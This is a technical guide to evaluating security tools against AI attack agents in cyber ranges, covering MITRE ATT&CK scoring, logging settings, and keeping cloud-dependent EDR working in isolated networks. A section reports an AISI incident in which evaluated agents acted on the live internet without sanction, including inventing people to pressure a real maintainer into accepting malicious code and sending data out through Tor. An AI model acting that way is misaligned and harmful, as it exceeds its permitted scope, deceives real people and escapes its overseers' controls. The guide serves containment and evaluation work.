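5. MITRE reviews the evidence, such as screenshots of alerts, and puts the result of each sub-step into a category.
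6. After a period for feedback, MITRE publishes the results for every product, without a ranking.

Vendors can prepare for the test. They know which kind of attacker to expect, and MITRE's Lex Crumpton explains in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that they also receive a list of techniques MITRE might use, but not the final selection.

In the detection tests, the whole attack runs without interference, so every sub-step gets a result. Since the 2020 round, MITRE has also offered protection tests, in which products may block the attack. A successful block would normally hide how the product handles later sub-steps, so in 2023 MITRE divided the 143 sub-steps into 13 separate tests. According to ESET's *Taking down Turla* (2023), the first sub-step of each test could run even if the product had blocked an earlier part of the attack. ESET's product blocked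 the attack in 10 of the 13 tests.

### Detection categories and labels

The 2022 round used the categories below. The examples imagine an attacker who creates an administrator account to keep access to a network.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The product has no sensor on that type of machine | The account is on a Linux server, which the product does not support |
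| None | The sensor has no data about the action | No record of the new account |
| Telemetry | The product recorded the action without judging it malicious | A record of the new account, but no alert |
| General | An alert with no explanation of the attacker's purpose or method | "Suspicious activity" |
| Tactic | The alert explains the purpose | "Attempt to keep access" |
| Technique | The alert explains the purpose and the method | "Attempt to keep access by creating an account" |

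Sophos lists only five categories for 2025, and Telemetry is no longer one of them. "None" now means that the product raised no alert, whether or not it recorded the action. AI evaluators should still separate recorded actions from unrecorded ones.

MITRE can add two labels to a detection. "Delayed" means the alert came late because it needed further processing, often by a person. "Configuration change" means the vendor altered its product after the test started. In 2024, vendors could use an optional fourth day to repeat steps after making such changes, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*.

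The second label does not cover changes a vendor makes before the test. Kaspersky says products in an earlier round had to start with their default settings. But Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) reports that in 2024 some vendors used settings designed for MITRE's criteria that would not have been practical for customers. A result without the label may therefore come from a specially prepared product.

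### One attack step, two results

Suppose a script has 90 sub-steps, and one of them creates a cloud account with administrator rights. In the first run, the product records the new account but raises no alert. The vendor then writes a rule for new administrator accounts, MITRE repeats the sub-step, and the product raises a detailed alert. The vendor does the same for 17 other sub-steps.

| | First run | After the configuration change |
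|---|---|---|
| New administrator account | Telemetry (None in 2025) | Technique, with the configuration change label |
| All sub-steps with an alert | 72 of 90 (80%) | 90 of 90 (100%) |

The vendor can now truthfully advertise 100% coverage, although it wrote 18 of the rules after watching the attack.

Sophos (2025) announced that its product had detected all 90 sub-steps in that year's round. According to a footnote, the figure comes from the configuration change run. The announcement gives no figure for the first run, so readers can't tell from it how much the changes helped.

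ESET was more open about its changes in 2023. When its product had recorded a sub-step without raising an alert, the company wrote a new rule and MITRE ran the sub-step again. ESET said it would test these rules on real-world data before deciding whether to include them in a later version. Customers might therefore never receive a rule that improved the published result.

Vendors can also reach a high figure by counting recorded events as detections. ESET writes in its summary that its product "detected" 111 of 143 sub-steps, but the text below reads "detected or recorded". Vendors can also count steps instead of sub-steps. CrowdStrike claimed full coverage of all 20 steps in the 2020 round, which contained 174 sub-steps. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* that its product missed 22 of those sub-steps and recorded another 88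 without raising an alert. That leaves 64 sub-steps with an alert (37%), although another figure in the same paper implies about 70.

A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek says that vendors claiming 100% are probably selecting favourable results, using unrealistic settings or treating the test as a competition. Palo Alto Networks' *19 Tested. One clear choice* makes one of the stronger claims, reporting Technique-level alerts for every sub-step in 2024 without delays or configuration changes.

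### How the test has changed

| Round | Attackers imitated | Products | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 | 12 | First round |
| 2019 | APT29 | 21 | |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 | Linux servers and protection tests |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 | Only the most detailed detection of each sub-step counts |
| 2023 | Turla | 30 (29 according to Techzine) | |
| 2024 | CL0P, LockBit and North Korean groups | 19 | macOS, false positives and alert volume |
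| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 | Cloud services and reconnaissance |

Before 2024, a product that raised an alert on every action would have achieved perfect coverage, although no security team could have used it. The 2024 counts of false positives (alerts on legitimate activity) and total alerts expose such products, but vendors could still advertise coverage alone, so the incentive to over-alert remained. Techzine reports that some vendors turned background noise into alerts in 2024. It also says that the result of one sub-step could depend on an earlier one, so a single missed alert might count against a product twice.

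MITRE (2025) added reconnaissance, in which an attacker gathers information about a target, and attacks on cloud services. The round also put more weight on blocking attacks and on alerts with enough detail to act on.

Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025) reports that legitimate administrators in the cloud scenario ran several of the same commands as the attacker. Sophos told them apart by context, such as whether the user had logged on from an external address and how rarely that computer ran the command. Evaluators who want to count false alarms in a range need similar activity, because a product can too easily ignore harmless actions that look nothing like an attack.

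Sophos judged the scenarios realistic overall but noted some exceptions. The computers representing the company's offices were virtual machines in the same Amazon cloud organisation as its cloud servers, so the attacker could run commands on them through a cloud management service. Sophos calls this setup atypical. A range built this way could make it easier for an AI agent to move between the office and the cloud than it would be at most companies.

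### Why large vendors withdrew

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that the company wanted to focus on new products and its Secure Future Initiative. In September, SentinelOne (2025) said it was prioritizing its product plans and work for customers. Palo Alto Networks also said it wanted to develop its products faster, and pointed to other independent tests it still took part in.

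MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, gave a fuller explanation in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He agreed that the test takes a lot of staff time and accepted that MITRE tries to make each round harder but does not always get the difficulty right. MITRE had also let its annual planning forum with vendors lapse. In the same article, Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike calls recent rounds "vendor theater" in which companies spend heavily on publicity. CrowdStrike took part in 2025, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as an excuse for withdrawing.

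The withdrawals make the 2025 results less useful to an evaluator. The three companies are among the six leading vendors that Prinos and Brush list, and a team that installs Microsoft Defender has no result from that round to compare with its own. Techzine adds that weaker participants also left and that the average result was close to 100%. An evaluator can't use the test to rank products when almost all of them get full marks.

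MITRE planned to revive the vendor forum for 2026. Field Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, announced in May that it would take part in that year's evaluations for the second time in a row. It was not among the 11 participants in the 2025 enterprise round, so the announcement may refer to another MITRE programme, such as its tests of managed security services. Evaluators who want to use the 2026 scenarios should check MITRE's results site for the attackers, participants and categories.

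### Connecting single steps into an attack

MITRE assesses each sub-step separately, but a security team also has to recognise which alerts belong to the same attack. Shen and colleagues studied this problem using about 16,400 detection results from the first four rounds, covering 37 vendors.

For the 2022 round, they redrew the attacks as graphs in which each point was an attack step. They connected two steps if the first had started the program that carried out the second, or if the second used a file that the first had written. They then kept only the steps that a product had recorded, and counted how many separate pieces the graph had.

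The attacks involved six machines, so complete records would form six pieces, or five for a product that did not support Linux. Records from 25 of the 30 products passed this check. Records from the other five broke into more pieces, up to 13.

A plain percentage gives every missed step the same weight, although some matter far more than others. In one attack, a Windows program loaded a malicious file that then carried out the later steps. If a product did not detect the file being loaded, nothing connected those steps to the document that had started the attack. Missing a less important file had no such effect.

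The 83% figure probably overstates how well the products connected the steps. Shen and colleagues drew the connections themselves, so a good result means only that a product had recorded the data needed to draw them. An analyst might still have seen a list of unconnected alerts.

The paper also argues that products need to connect the steps of an attack to block it reliably, because a single step often looks harmless. Its main evidence comes from the 2022 protection tests, where MITRE split one continuous attack into four tests. Of the 22 products, 16 blocked the attack in the first test, 12 in the second and 15 in the third, while 21 blocked each of two other attacks on Windows.

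This supports the argument but does not prove it. The three tests also used actions that are hard to judge in any context because they resemble an administrator's work. In addition, 20 products blocked the fourth test from the same attack. A better experiment would run the same action both on its own and as part of a longer attack.

Shen and colleagues also found that an ATT&CK technique is too broad a unit for measuring coverage. Every product recorded the technique "Archive Collected Data" in the 2020 round, but only 1 of 30 did in 2022. Attackers can carry out the same technique in very different ways, and each way may need a different sensor, so the drop does not mean that all the products became worse. Clancy also warns against using the rounds to measure progress over time, because the attacks change every year.

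### What AI evaluators can reuse

AI evaluators can use the older detection categories and the label for delayed alerts as they are. They can also publish a list of the agent's actions with the result for each, leaving out details that would help a real attacker.

Evaluators should disclose more about configuration changes than MITRE does. Prinos and Brush point out that MITRE's public results do not include the specific policy changes vendors made. If an evaluator publishes the old settings, the new settings and the results of both, readers can judge whether a company would plausibly have made the same change.

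An evaluator can also divide a range test, as MITRE divides its protection tests, so that an early block does not end it. The evaluator can save the range at several points and start further runs from each, with the access that an attacker would have gained by then. The results should stay separate from those of complete runs, because the agent started with access that it did not gain itself.

MITRE's percentages depend on using the same script for every product. If the script has 90 sub-steps, each product's detections are counted out of 90. An AI agent chooses its own path, so one run might contain 40 relevant actions and the next 120. The agent might repeat a failed command 30 times or never try a technique that the sensors detect well. Coverage per step therefore has no fixed denominator across runs, and the percentages from two runs may describe quite different attacks.

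### Replacing the fixed denominator

The evaluator can build a denominator for each run from the attacker-side log, since the telemetry leaves out any action that the sensors missed.

Before the first run, the evaluator should define which actions count as relevant and when repeated attempts count as one. For example, the same action by the same account against the same machine within ten minutes might count once. Someone who has not seen the alerts should then label the log, so that the results can't influence which actions are counted. After that, the evaluator can match each action to the telemetry by computer and time, as Prinos and Brush did.

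The resulting percentage describes one run well, but it can mislead when an evaluator compares agents. Suppose two agents each perform 40 actions against the same tools:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Network searches with an alert | 6 of 30 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Credential theft attempts with an alert | 8 of 10 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| All actions with an alert | 14 of 40 (35%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
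| Coverage adjusted to an equal mix | 50% | 50% |

The tools were equally good at noticing each kind of action from both agents. The totals differ only because Agent B attempted more credential theft. To remove this effect, the evaluator chooses a standard mix of actions before the tests and calculates:

adjusted coverage = Σ *w*ₖ × (*a*ₖ / *n*ₖ)

Here, *n*ₖ is the number of actions of kind *k* that the agent performed, *a*ₖ is the number of those that raised an alert, and *w*ₖ is that kind's share of the standard mix. The shares add up to 1. In the example, both shares are 0.5, so each agent's result is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%.

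Both figures belong in the results because adjusted coverage shows how the tools perform on a similar set of actions, while the unadjusted total shows how much of this agent's activity they detected. A company facing Agent A would see alerts for only about a third of the agent's actions.

The kinds of action should be narrower than ATT&CK techniques when a technique covers very different methods. If an agent never attempted one kind, its coverage for that kind is unknown, not zero. The evaluator should then compare the agents only on the kinds that both attempted, rescale the shares to add up to 1, and list the kinds left out. Combining several runs gives more actions of each kind, but actions within a run influence one another, so ten runs of 40 actions each provide less evidence than 400 independent actions. Uncertainty estimates should therefore treat the run as the unit.

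Evaluators can also use the number of runs as the denominator. They might report that the agent gained control of the domain in 10 runs, and that the tools raised an alert about the agent beforehand in 7 of them. Unlike coverage, this figure does not depend on how many commands the agent used, and it shows how often a security team would have had a chance to respond. Evaluators need a separate count for runs in which the agent never gained control.

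The evaluator can still measure the sensors themselves against a fixed denominator by running a scripted attack or a set of atomic tests on the same network. Atomic tests are small scripted actions that each reproduce one technique.

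## Setting operating system logging

By default, Windows and Linux record only part of what an attacker does. An atomic test leaves no event in the log if the audit policy excludes that kind of action. The evaluator has to decide how much the machines in a range should log, which affects how well anyone can reconstruct a run and how many detection rules can work.

### What Windows and Linux log by default

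Current versions of Windows record successful and failed logons by default, but not process starts. Microsoft's *Audit policy recommendations* lists the default audit settings, a baseline for computers with average security needs, and a stronger set of recommendations. The table compares the defaults and the baseline with settings that would suit a researcher. PowerShell is Windows' scripting tool, and a script block is a piece of code it runs.

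| Event | Windows default | Microsoft's baseline | Research setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logon (4624, 4625) | Successes and failures | Successes and failures | Successes and failures |
| Logoff (4634) | On | On | On |
| Password check (4776) | Off | Successes | Successes and failures |
| New or changed account (4720 and others) | Successes | Successes | Successes and failures |
| Process start (4688) | Off | On | On |
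| Full command in the process event | Off | Not covered | On |
| PowerShell script block (4104) | Off for most scripts | Not covered | On |
| Directory access (4662) | Depends on the server's role | No recommendation | On for domain controllers |
| Certificate request (4886, 4887) | Off | No recommendation | On for certificate servers |
| File access (4663) | Off | No recommendation | On for important folders |

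Some of these events need a second setting. Windows records access to a file or directory object only if that object has its own auditing entry, and a certificate server has separate audit options.

CISA's *Configure Windows Audit Policy* advises organisations to meet at least Microsoft's baseline. It also warns that using Windows's basic and advanced audit policies together can give unexpected results. The command `auditpol /get /category:*` lists the settings a machine is actually using, so an evaluator should save its output from every Windows machine in the range.

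Microsoft describes the baseline as a starting point for computers not known to be under successful attack, which suits a simulated company that hasn't noticed the intruder yet. But *Quality over Quantity*, a SANS research paper, points out that Microsoft does not explain how it developed the settings, so they are better evidence of what a careful administrator might choose than of what detects attacks.

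The Australian Signals Directorate's *Windows event logging and forwarding* recommends Sysmon as well as stronger audit settings. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes benchmarks for Windows and Linux. In 2024, Australia issued broader guidance on event logging with several partner countries. An evaluator who adopts any of these documents should publish its name and version, along with any changes they made to it.

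Common Linux distributions log remote logons and uses of `sudo`, the command for acting as an administrator, but not every program that starts. An administrator can record program starts by adding rules to auditd, the Linux audit service. Red Hat Enterprise Linux normally includes auditd but not these rules, and Ubuntu administrators usually have to install auditd first.

### Sysmon becomes part of Windows

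Windows' own logs leave gaps even with strong settings. *Building a Detection Foundation*, a series by the security company TrustedSec, gives the example of investigators who know that PowerShell ran but not what it connected to (Perez, 2026). Sysmon can record the connection and the program that made it.

Administrators used to download Sysmon separately, and Techzine notes that this version had no official support for production use. Microsoft then announced that Windows would include Sysmon from the following year. A test version of Windows 11 included Sysmon in February 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7733 (Dev Channel)* (2026). TurboGeek's *Windows 11 Now Has Built-In Sysmon* reports that the March 2026 update KB5079473 made it an optional feature of Windows 11.

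In the test version, Sysmon was off until an administrator enabled the feature and ran `sysmon -i`, so evaluators still can't assume that a new Windows 11 computer has Sysmon data. The administrator also had to remove the downloaded version before enabling the built-in one, which matters to teams that reuse old machine images. TurboGeek describes built-in Sysmon only for Windows 11, so evaluators should check whether their servers have it.

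Sysmon's default configuration does not record network connections. A team can start from a public configuration, such as SwiftOnSecurity's for Sysmon or Florian Roth's for auditd, but should check that this configuration records the events the team's detection rules use.

### How many rules can work

Sigma is a public format for detection rules, and each rule specifies the type of log it needs. Security Onion's *Sigma Logsource Coverage* counts the rules for each log type as of mid-2026. Security Onion imports about 1,451 rules for Windows computers by default, and 732 of them (50%) need logs of process starts. Windows does not log process starts by default, so one setting affects half of these rules.

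The counts also make it possible to estimate how many rules would have any data under different settings:

| Logging on the Windows computers | Rules with data | Share of 1,451 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows defaults | Up to 176 | 12% |
| Hardened Windows logs, without Sysmon | About 1,024 to 1,172 | 71% to 81% |
| Windows defaults and Elastic Defend | Up to 1,283 | 88% |
| Hardened Windows logs, Elastic Defend and Sysmon | Up to 1,451 | 100% |

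The range in the second row depends on whether the 148 registry rules can use Windows' own logs. Many Sigma rules use Sysmon's field names, but Yamato Security's *hayabusa-rules* contains versions of the process and registry rules that also work on the built-in logs. Without this conversion, the original rules may never match anything in those logs.

These figures are upper limits because some of the 176 rules need audit settings that are off by default, and some process rules depend on details that event 4688 doesn't contain.

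Yamato Security, a Japanese community that develops free log analysis tools, gives similar figures. DEV.co's *EnableWindowsLogSettings*, a summary of Yamato Security's configuration guide, reports that about 10% to 20% of Sigma rules are usable with default logging and about 75% with full configuration. According to the summary, Sysmon makes a further 1,382 rules usable. In a set of 4,000 rules, however, full configuration would leave only about 1,000 unusable, so many of the 1,382 probably also work with Windows' own process events.

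A range team can run the same kind of check on its own machines. *Mind the Gaps* (Takahashi and Mathis, 2025) presents WELA, a tool that compares a computer's audit settings with more than 4,000 Sigma rules and lists what the computer could and could not detect.

Counts of usable rules are most useful for finding rules that cannot work at all. They don't measure the share of attacks that a company would notice, because hundreds of rules may cover malware that an AI agent never uses, while a single rule might cover something it does in every run. The counts also differ greatly between operating systems. Security Onion imports only about 98 Linux rules by default, so a lack of alerts from a Linux server may reveal little about the agent.

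Elastic Defend makes up for most of the weak defaults, but it does not record when one program opens another program's memory, which attackers do to steal credentials. The 18 default rules for this behaviour need Sysmon. According to Security Onion, its converted Sysmon rules can also match unrelated events, so the rules need review before an evaluator counts their alerts.

### Detectors that need particular events

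*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated defender that combines fixed rules with a language model. The defender was tested on two ranges that used Security Onion and Velociraptor. Nine of its fixed detectors look for attacks on ordinary company computers, and the paper lists the events each one needs.

On computers with default Windows logging and no Sysmon, six of the nine detectors would lack the data they need. These six detect misused certificates, accounts created with those certificates, credential theft from memory, programs started from suspicious folders, connections to known attackers, and newly written malicious programs. The detector for suspicious logons would still have most of its data. The detector for programs that restart with the computer would detect new services but not registry changes. Only the detector based on Suricata's network alerts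 would be unaffected.

In one test attack, the attacker used a stolen administrator account to copy the password hashes of the whole domain. The only early sign was event 4662, which records access to the directory. Because the same event appears when domain controllers synchronise, the fixed rules could not treat it as proof of an attack. The attacker took all five files BlueSTAR was meant to protect with the fixed rules alone, and none when the language model was added.

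If the domain controller had not recorded event 4662, the model would have had no early warning and might have done no better than the fixed rules. Microsoft's baseline gives no recommendation for this event. Two teams could therefore follow the baseline, differ on whether to log directory access, and reach opposite conclusions about the same defender.

### A remote logon followed by a new process

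Suppose an AI agent uses an administrator's account to log on to a file server from another computer. The agent starts `tool.exe`, which connects to a third computer, and then logs off.

| Time | Action | Windows defaults | Microsoft's baseline | Research settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Remote logon | Event 4624 with the account, source address and logon ID | The same | The same |
| 14:02:15 | `tool.exe` starts | Nothing | Event 4688 with the program, account and logon ID | Event 4688 with the full command; Sysmon event 1 adds the file's hash |
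| 14:02:17 | `tool.exe` connects to another computer | Nothing | Nothing | Sysmon event 3 with the program and the destination |
| 14:05:00 | Logoff | Event 4634 | The same | The same |

With the default settings, a rule can use only the logon and logoff, which look much like an administrator's normal work. The baseline also records enough for a rule to alert when an administrator account starts an unfamiliar program soon after a remote logon. With the research settings, the evaluator can also see which options the agent gave the program and where it connected.

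If the agent had used PowerShell, script block logging would also have saved the code. The default logs would have shown that PowerShell started, but usually not what the script did.

The logon ID connects a program to the session that started it. TrustedSec warns that Windows can reuse logon IDs, so an analyst without the logoff event may attribute a later user's activity to the attacker. An evaluator should match events by computer and logon ID, and only between logon and logoff.

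### How soon a log overwrites itself

The Windows Security log has a default maximum size of 20 MB, and new events then replace the oldest. The time before this happens is:

time = log size / (events per second × average event size)

If a busy server writes 10 events per second, averaging 1,000 bytes each, its 20 MB log keeps only the last 35 minutes. If hardened settings triple the number of events, the log keeps less than 12 minutes unless the administrator also enlarges it.

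The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) recommends a maximum log size of 2,097,152 KB (2 GB). At 10 events per second, a log of this size would hold about 60 hours of events, enough for three typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy. A 20 MB log could hold a whole 15.4-hour run only if the server wrote fewer than about 0.4 events per second.

Default Windows logs can thus lose evidence during a run, whereas the firewalls in the Sophos cases kept their records for a day or a week. Continuous forwarding prevents most of the loss, because the collector receives a copy before Windows overwrites the original. It doesn't help if the forwarding program stops or skips some events. Evaluators who fetch logs from the machines after a run, as Prinos and Brush did, need large local logs as well.

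Central storage for a small range is affordable. Boboila and colleagues measured 167 events per second, including network records, from the sensors of a range with ten company computers. Each event was 5,000 to 7,000 characters long. At 6,000 bytes per event, a 15.4-hour run would produce about 56 GB before compression. The measurement covered only short periods, so a team should repeat it on its own range during a trial attack.

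### Separate logs for the researcher and the defender

Researchers have good reasons to record as much as possible. But if the simulated company's detection rules can also use every Sysmon event and PowerShell script, the company has more data than many real ones, and an AI agent might appear easier to catch than it would be in those companies.

More data does not always help the defender, though. Boboila and colleagues gave a small language model, GPT-4o mini, the raw logs of an attack and recorded the actions it would have taken. Only 18 of the 469 actions (4%) were correct, and 313 would have cut off the defender's own machine. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose no correct actions in a sample of 20 sets of raw logs. When software first reduced the logs to a short list of suspicious findings, GPT-4o mini chose four actions, all correct. The test used only one attack, but it suggests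 that extra logs can overwhelm an automated defender that receives them unfiltered.

The evaluator can avoid choosing between good records and a realistic defender by keeping two sets of logs:

1. Configure every machine with the research settings and send all events to a store that the agent cannot reach.
2. Choose the settings of the simulated company, such as the Windows defaults or Microsoft's baseline.
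3. Copy to the company's SIEM only the events that those settings would have produced. Remove extra details too, such as the full command in event 4688 if the company would not have logged it.
4. Delete events from the company's SIEM when its retention period ends, but keep them in the research store.
5. Run the detection rules, and any human or AI defender, only on the company's SIEM.

The rules should run only on data that the company would have recorded. Running them on all the data and deleting some alerts afterwards is less reliable, because a rule that combines a logon with a process start needs both events, and an exception might depend on a detail missing from the company's data.

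The evaluator can check the filter by running the same atomic tests on two copies of a machine, one with the research settings and one with the company's real settings. The filtered events from the first copy should match the events from the second. Any difference points to a mistake in the filter or an event that one setting produces unexpectedly.

The evaluator can also reuse one run to compare several companies' logging settings, as long as no defender interferes with the attack. A few runs with the real settings are still a useful check, because an agent might notice Sysmon or an unusually detailed local log.

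The filter cannot weaken an EDR product that makes its decisions on the computer itself. A company without EDR on some of its servers therefore needs a range where those servers also have no EDR.

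## Running cloud-dependent detection in an isolated network

Many EDR products need an internet connection to work fully because part of their detection runs on the vendor's servers. But an evaluator has good reason to cut a range off from the internet, because an AI agent could otherwise attack someone outside it. The evaluator must either accept weaker detection or open a connection that the agent might also use.

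### What the vendor's servers do

Cloud-delivered protection is detection that depends on a live query to the vendor's servers. When Microsoft Defender finds a suspicious file, it can send details to Microsoft, where machine-learning models assess them. It can also upload the file for Microsoft to run in a separate environment and observe. With these checks, Defender can block a new malicious program within seconds.

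| Function | What the vendor's servers add | What remains without them |
|---|---|---|
| File reputation | How old a file is and how common it is among all customers | Data from the last update |
| Machine-learning verdicts | Models that run on the vendor's servers | Any models installed on the computer |
| Sample analysis | A controlled test of the file | Nothing, unless the range has its own analysis appliance |
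| Correlation across customers | Signs that the same attack has hit other companies | Nothing |
| Managed hunting | The vendor's analysts search the telemetry for attackers | Nothing |
| Alert console, in many products | Storage, search and a list of alerts | Notifications and logs on each computer |

Some of Defender's attack surface reduction rules also work fully only with cloud access. One blocks programs that are too new or too rare, unless they are on a trusted list. A tool that an AI agent has just written would be both, so losing this rule could matter a great deal in a range.

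Microsoft warns that EDR data, automated investigation and remote command sessions will not work as expected if Defender loses its connection. The antivirus component keeps working but reports to the console only when the connection returns. Microsoft's *Configure your network environment to ensure connectivity with Defender for Endpoint service* states that the product does not support computers without a direct or relayed connection to its cloud services. A result from a fully isolated copy of Defender is therefore weak evidence of how it performs in companies that use it as Microsoft intends.

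Other products keep more of their functions. According to Check Point's *Capabilities of Offline Client*, a computer that can't reach its management server still has antivirus, ransomware protection and behavioural detection, although the signatures are no longer updated. It loses URL filtering and can't send data to the vendor's threat-hunting service. An isolated computer might therefore detect an AI agent without adding anything to the central records, so the evaluator would have to collect the local alerts before rebuilding the machine.

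### How much detection falls offline

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) compared 20 consumer security products on 10,000 recent malicious files. Each product scanned the files with and without an internet connection. The table shows the share of files that each of six products detected in these scans.

| Product | Offline | Online | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
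| Bitdefender | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 5.7 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 7.8 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 8.9 |
| Sophos | 85.5% | 96.8% | 11.3 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 32.1 |

Microsoft's product missed nearly six times as many files offline as online (about 1,080 versus 190). The median loss across all 20 products was only 2.4 points. Five products lost nothing, but four of those use Bitdefender's engine, so they are not independent evidence that local detection is usually enough.

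The loss could be larger for a brand-new file. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the start of February and tested the products in early March, which gave vendors about a month to add the files to their local updates. Scripts and programs that an AI agent writes itself would not be in any update.

These rates also measure only the detection of files. An AI agent that logs on with a stolen password and uses the tools built into Windows may never create a malicious file. AV-Comparatives also tested behavioural detection by running every file that the scans had missed, and Microsoft's product then stopped 99.93% of the full set. But AV-Comparatives ran the files only with a connection, so there is no equivalent offline figure.

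AV-Comparatives notes that false alarms can rise without a connection, because the product can't check a harmless file against the vendor's list of trusted files. More alerts offline would therefore not necessarily mean better detection.

A second test, AV-Comparatives' *Operational Technology (OT) Certification Test 2026* (2026), was fully offline. Testers made five attempts to run untrusted code on a Windows 10 computer, assuming the attacker already had access to it. To pass, a product had to block all five and still allow a legitimate software update. AV-Comparatives certified two products, including Trellix Endpoint Security 10.7.

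Local protection can therefore be strong against malicious programs. But Trellix chose a hardened configuration for the test, and products that need the cloud were not eligible. The test also left out movement between computers, which makes up much of an attack on an Active Directory range.

An evaluator can measure how much detection a particular range loses offline by running each atomic test with the connection open and then closed. Published figures can't substitute for this measurement. If 40 tests trigger alerts on 22 actions online and 15 offline, the results should state the difference and list the seven missing alerts. Opening the connection is much less risky for these tests because they don't involve an AI agent.

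### AISI's July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The evaluation covered seven models on two ranges, with 122 runs in total. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Its investigation found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

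In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates may not apply to other ranges. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended scope. One agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used. An open internet connection can therefore also spoil the measurements, because runs that share information are no longer independent.

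AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so the agents did not break out of their sandbox. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access and found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, up to three days before the alert. AISI says monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. An evaluator who opens a connection for a security product should therefore block every other destination in advance and watch the permitted traffic from outside the range. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet this way. Such an instruction is worth adding, but it can't replace a technical restriction.

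Besides tightening its controls, AISI will now require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that AISI has also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts to check whether earlier agents had done the same thing.

### Four ways to connect the tools

An evaluator can keep the range isolated, pass only the security product's traffic through a relay, run the product's management server inside the range, or send the telemetry out after the run.

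| Option | What the tools can detect | What could leave the range | How to test the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Whatever the local rules and models recognise | Nothing over the network, if the isolation works | Try outside addresses and name lookups from every machine, and confirm that all fail |
| Relay for the security product | Nearly everything the product offers, including cloud verdicts | Telemetry, file samples, and anything else sent to the approved addresses | Request an unapproved address directly and through the relay, and confirm that both fail |
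| Management server in the range | Local detections, with central search across the range | Nothing, unless the server contacts the vendor for updates or file checks | Repeat the isolation test on the server, and record all its connections |
| Telemetry sent out later | Local detections during the run and cloud detections afterwards, too late to block anything | Telemetry and samples, plus traffic from programs that the AI agent left behind | Confirm that all connections fail during the run, then test the relay before opening it |

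Full isolation is the safest choice, and open-source tools lose very little from it. With a commercial product, the evaluator should publish the measured loss next to the alert counts, so readers don't mistake a missing cloud verdict for a failure of the product.

#### A relay for one product

Sykes (2025), in *Solving Network Connectivity for MDE and MDI*, describes a relay that Microsoft's incident responders use when they install Defender on a breached company's network. Each computer's Defender software connects to the relay, which allows connections only to destinations on Microsoft's list. The operating system itself has no internet access. Sykes reports that a relay with four processor cores and 16 GB of memory has served tens of thousands of computers, so a small server is enough for a range.

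By default, the relay accepts connections from any private network address, which could include the AI agent's starting machine. An evaluator should allow connections only from the computers that run Defender, and should block administrative access to the relay from inside the range. The AI agent may still take over one of the permitted computers, so the list of destinations the relay allows has to be as short as possible.

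Filtering by domain name gives the evaluator more control than filtering by IP address. Microsoft offers groups of IP addresses for firewalls that can't filter by name, but the group that receives EDR data also receives diagnostic traffic for other Microsoft services. Defender needs DNS lookups with either method. The range's DNS server should answer only for approved names, because unrestricted lookups would give traffic another route out of the range.

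The relay can't inspect the traffic it passes on, because Defender accepts only particular security certificates and decrypting the traffic breaks the connection. The evaluator can still record the destination, time and size of each transfer, and stop the run if these look unusual.

If an unreleased AI model writes an attack program, Defender might upload the program to Microsoft as a sample. The evaluator can switch off sample uploads, but this also disables the feature that blocks new malware within seconds, and the telemetry can still contain the AI agent's commands.

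A relay can also fail without anyone noticing. Some relays require a user to log on, and Microsoft warns that Defender may then work during installation, while an administrator is logged on, and stop afterwards. In a range without users, it would normally stay stopped. A reader commented on Sykes's article that signature updates can take a different route from the rest of Defender's traffic, and a Microsoft employee confirmed this.

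Microsoft provides a command that tests Defender's connection to the cloud, and a harmless file that Defender blocks if the connection works. The evaluator should use both before the AI agent starts, then have a scheduled task repeat the command when nobody is logged on.

#### Local servers and delayed uploads

A management server inside the range restores the console without an outside connection. Wazuh works this way, and Elastic can too. Check Point's customers can also add a local appliance for analysing samples. The trade publication asmag lists the on-premises version of Kaspersky EDR Expert, a full EDR product, as one of nine products certified in a 2026 test round. "On-premises" describes where the server runs, so the evaluator still has to check which functions need the vendor's cloud and how to import updates safely.

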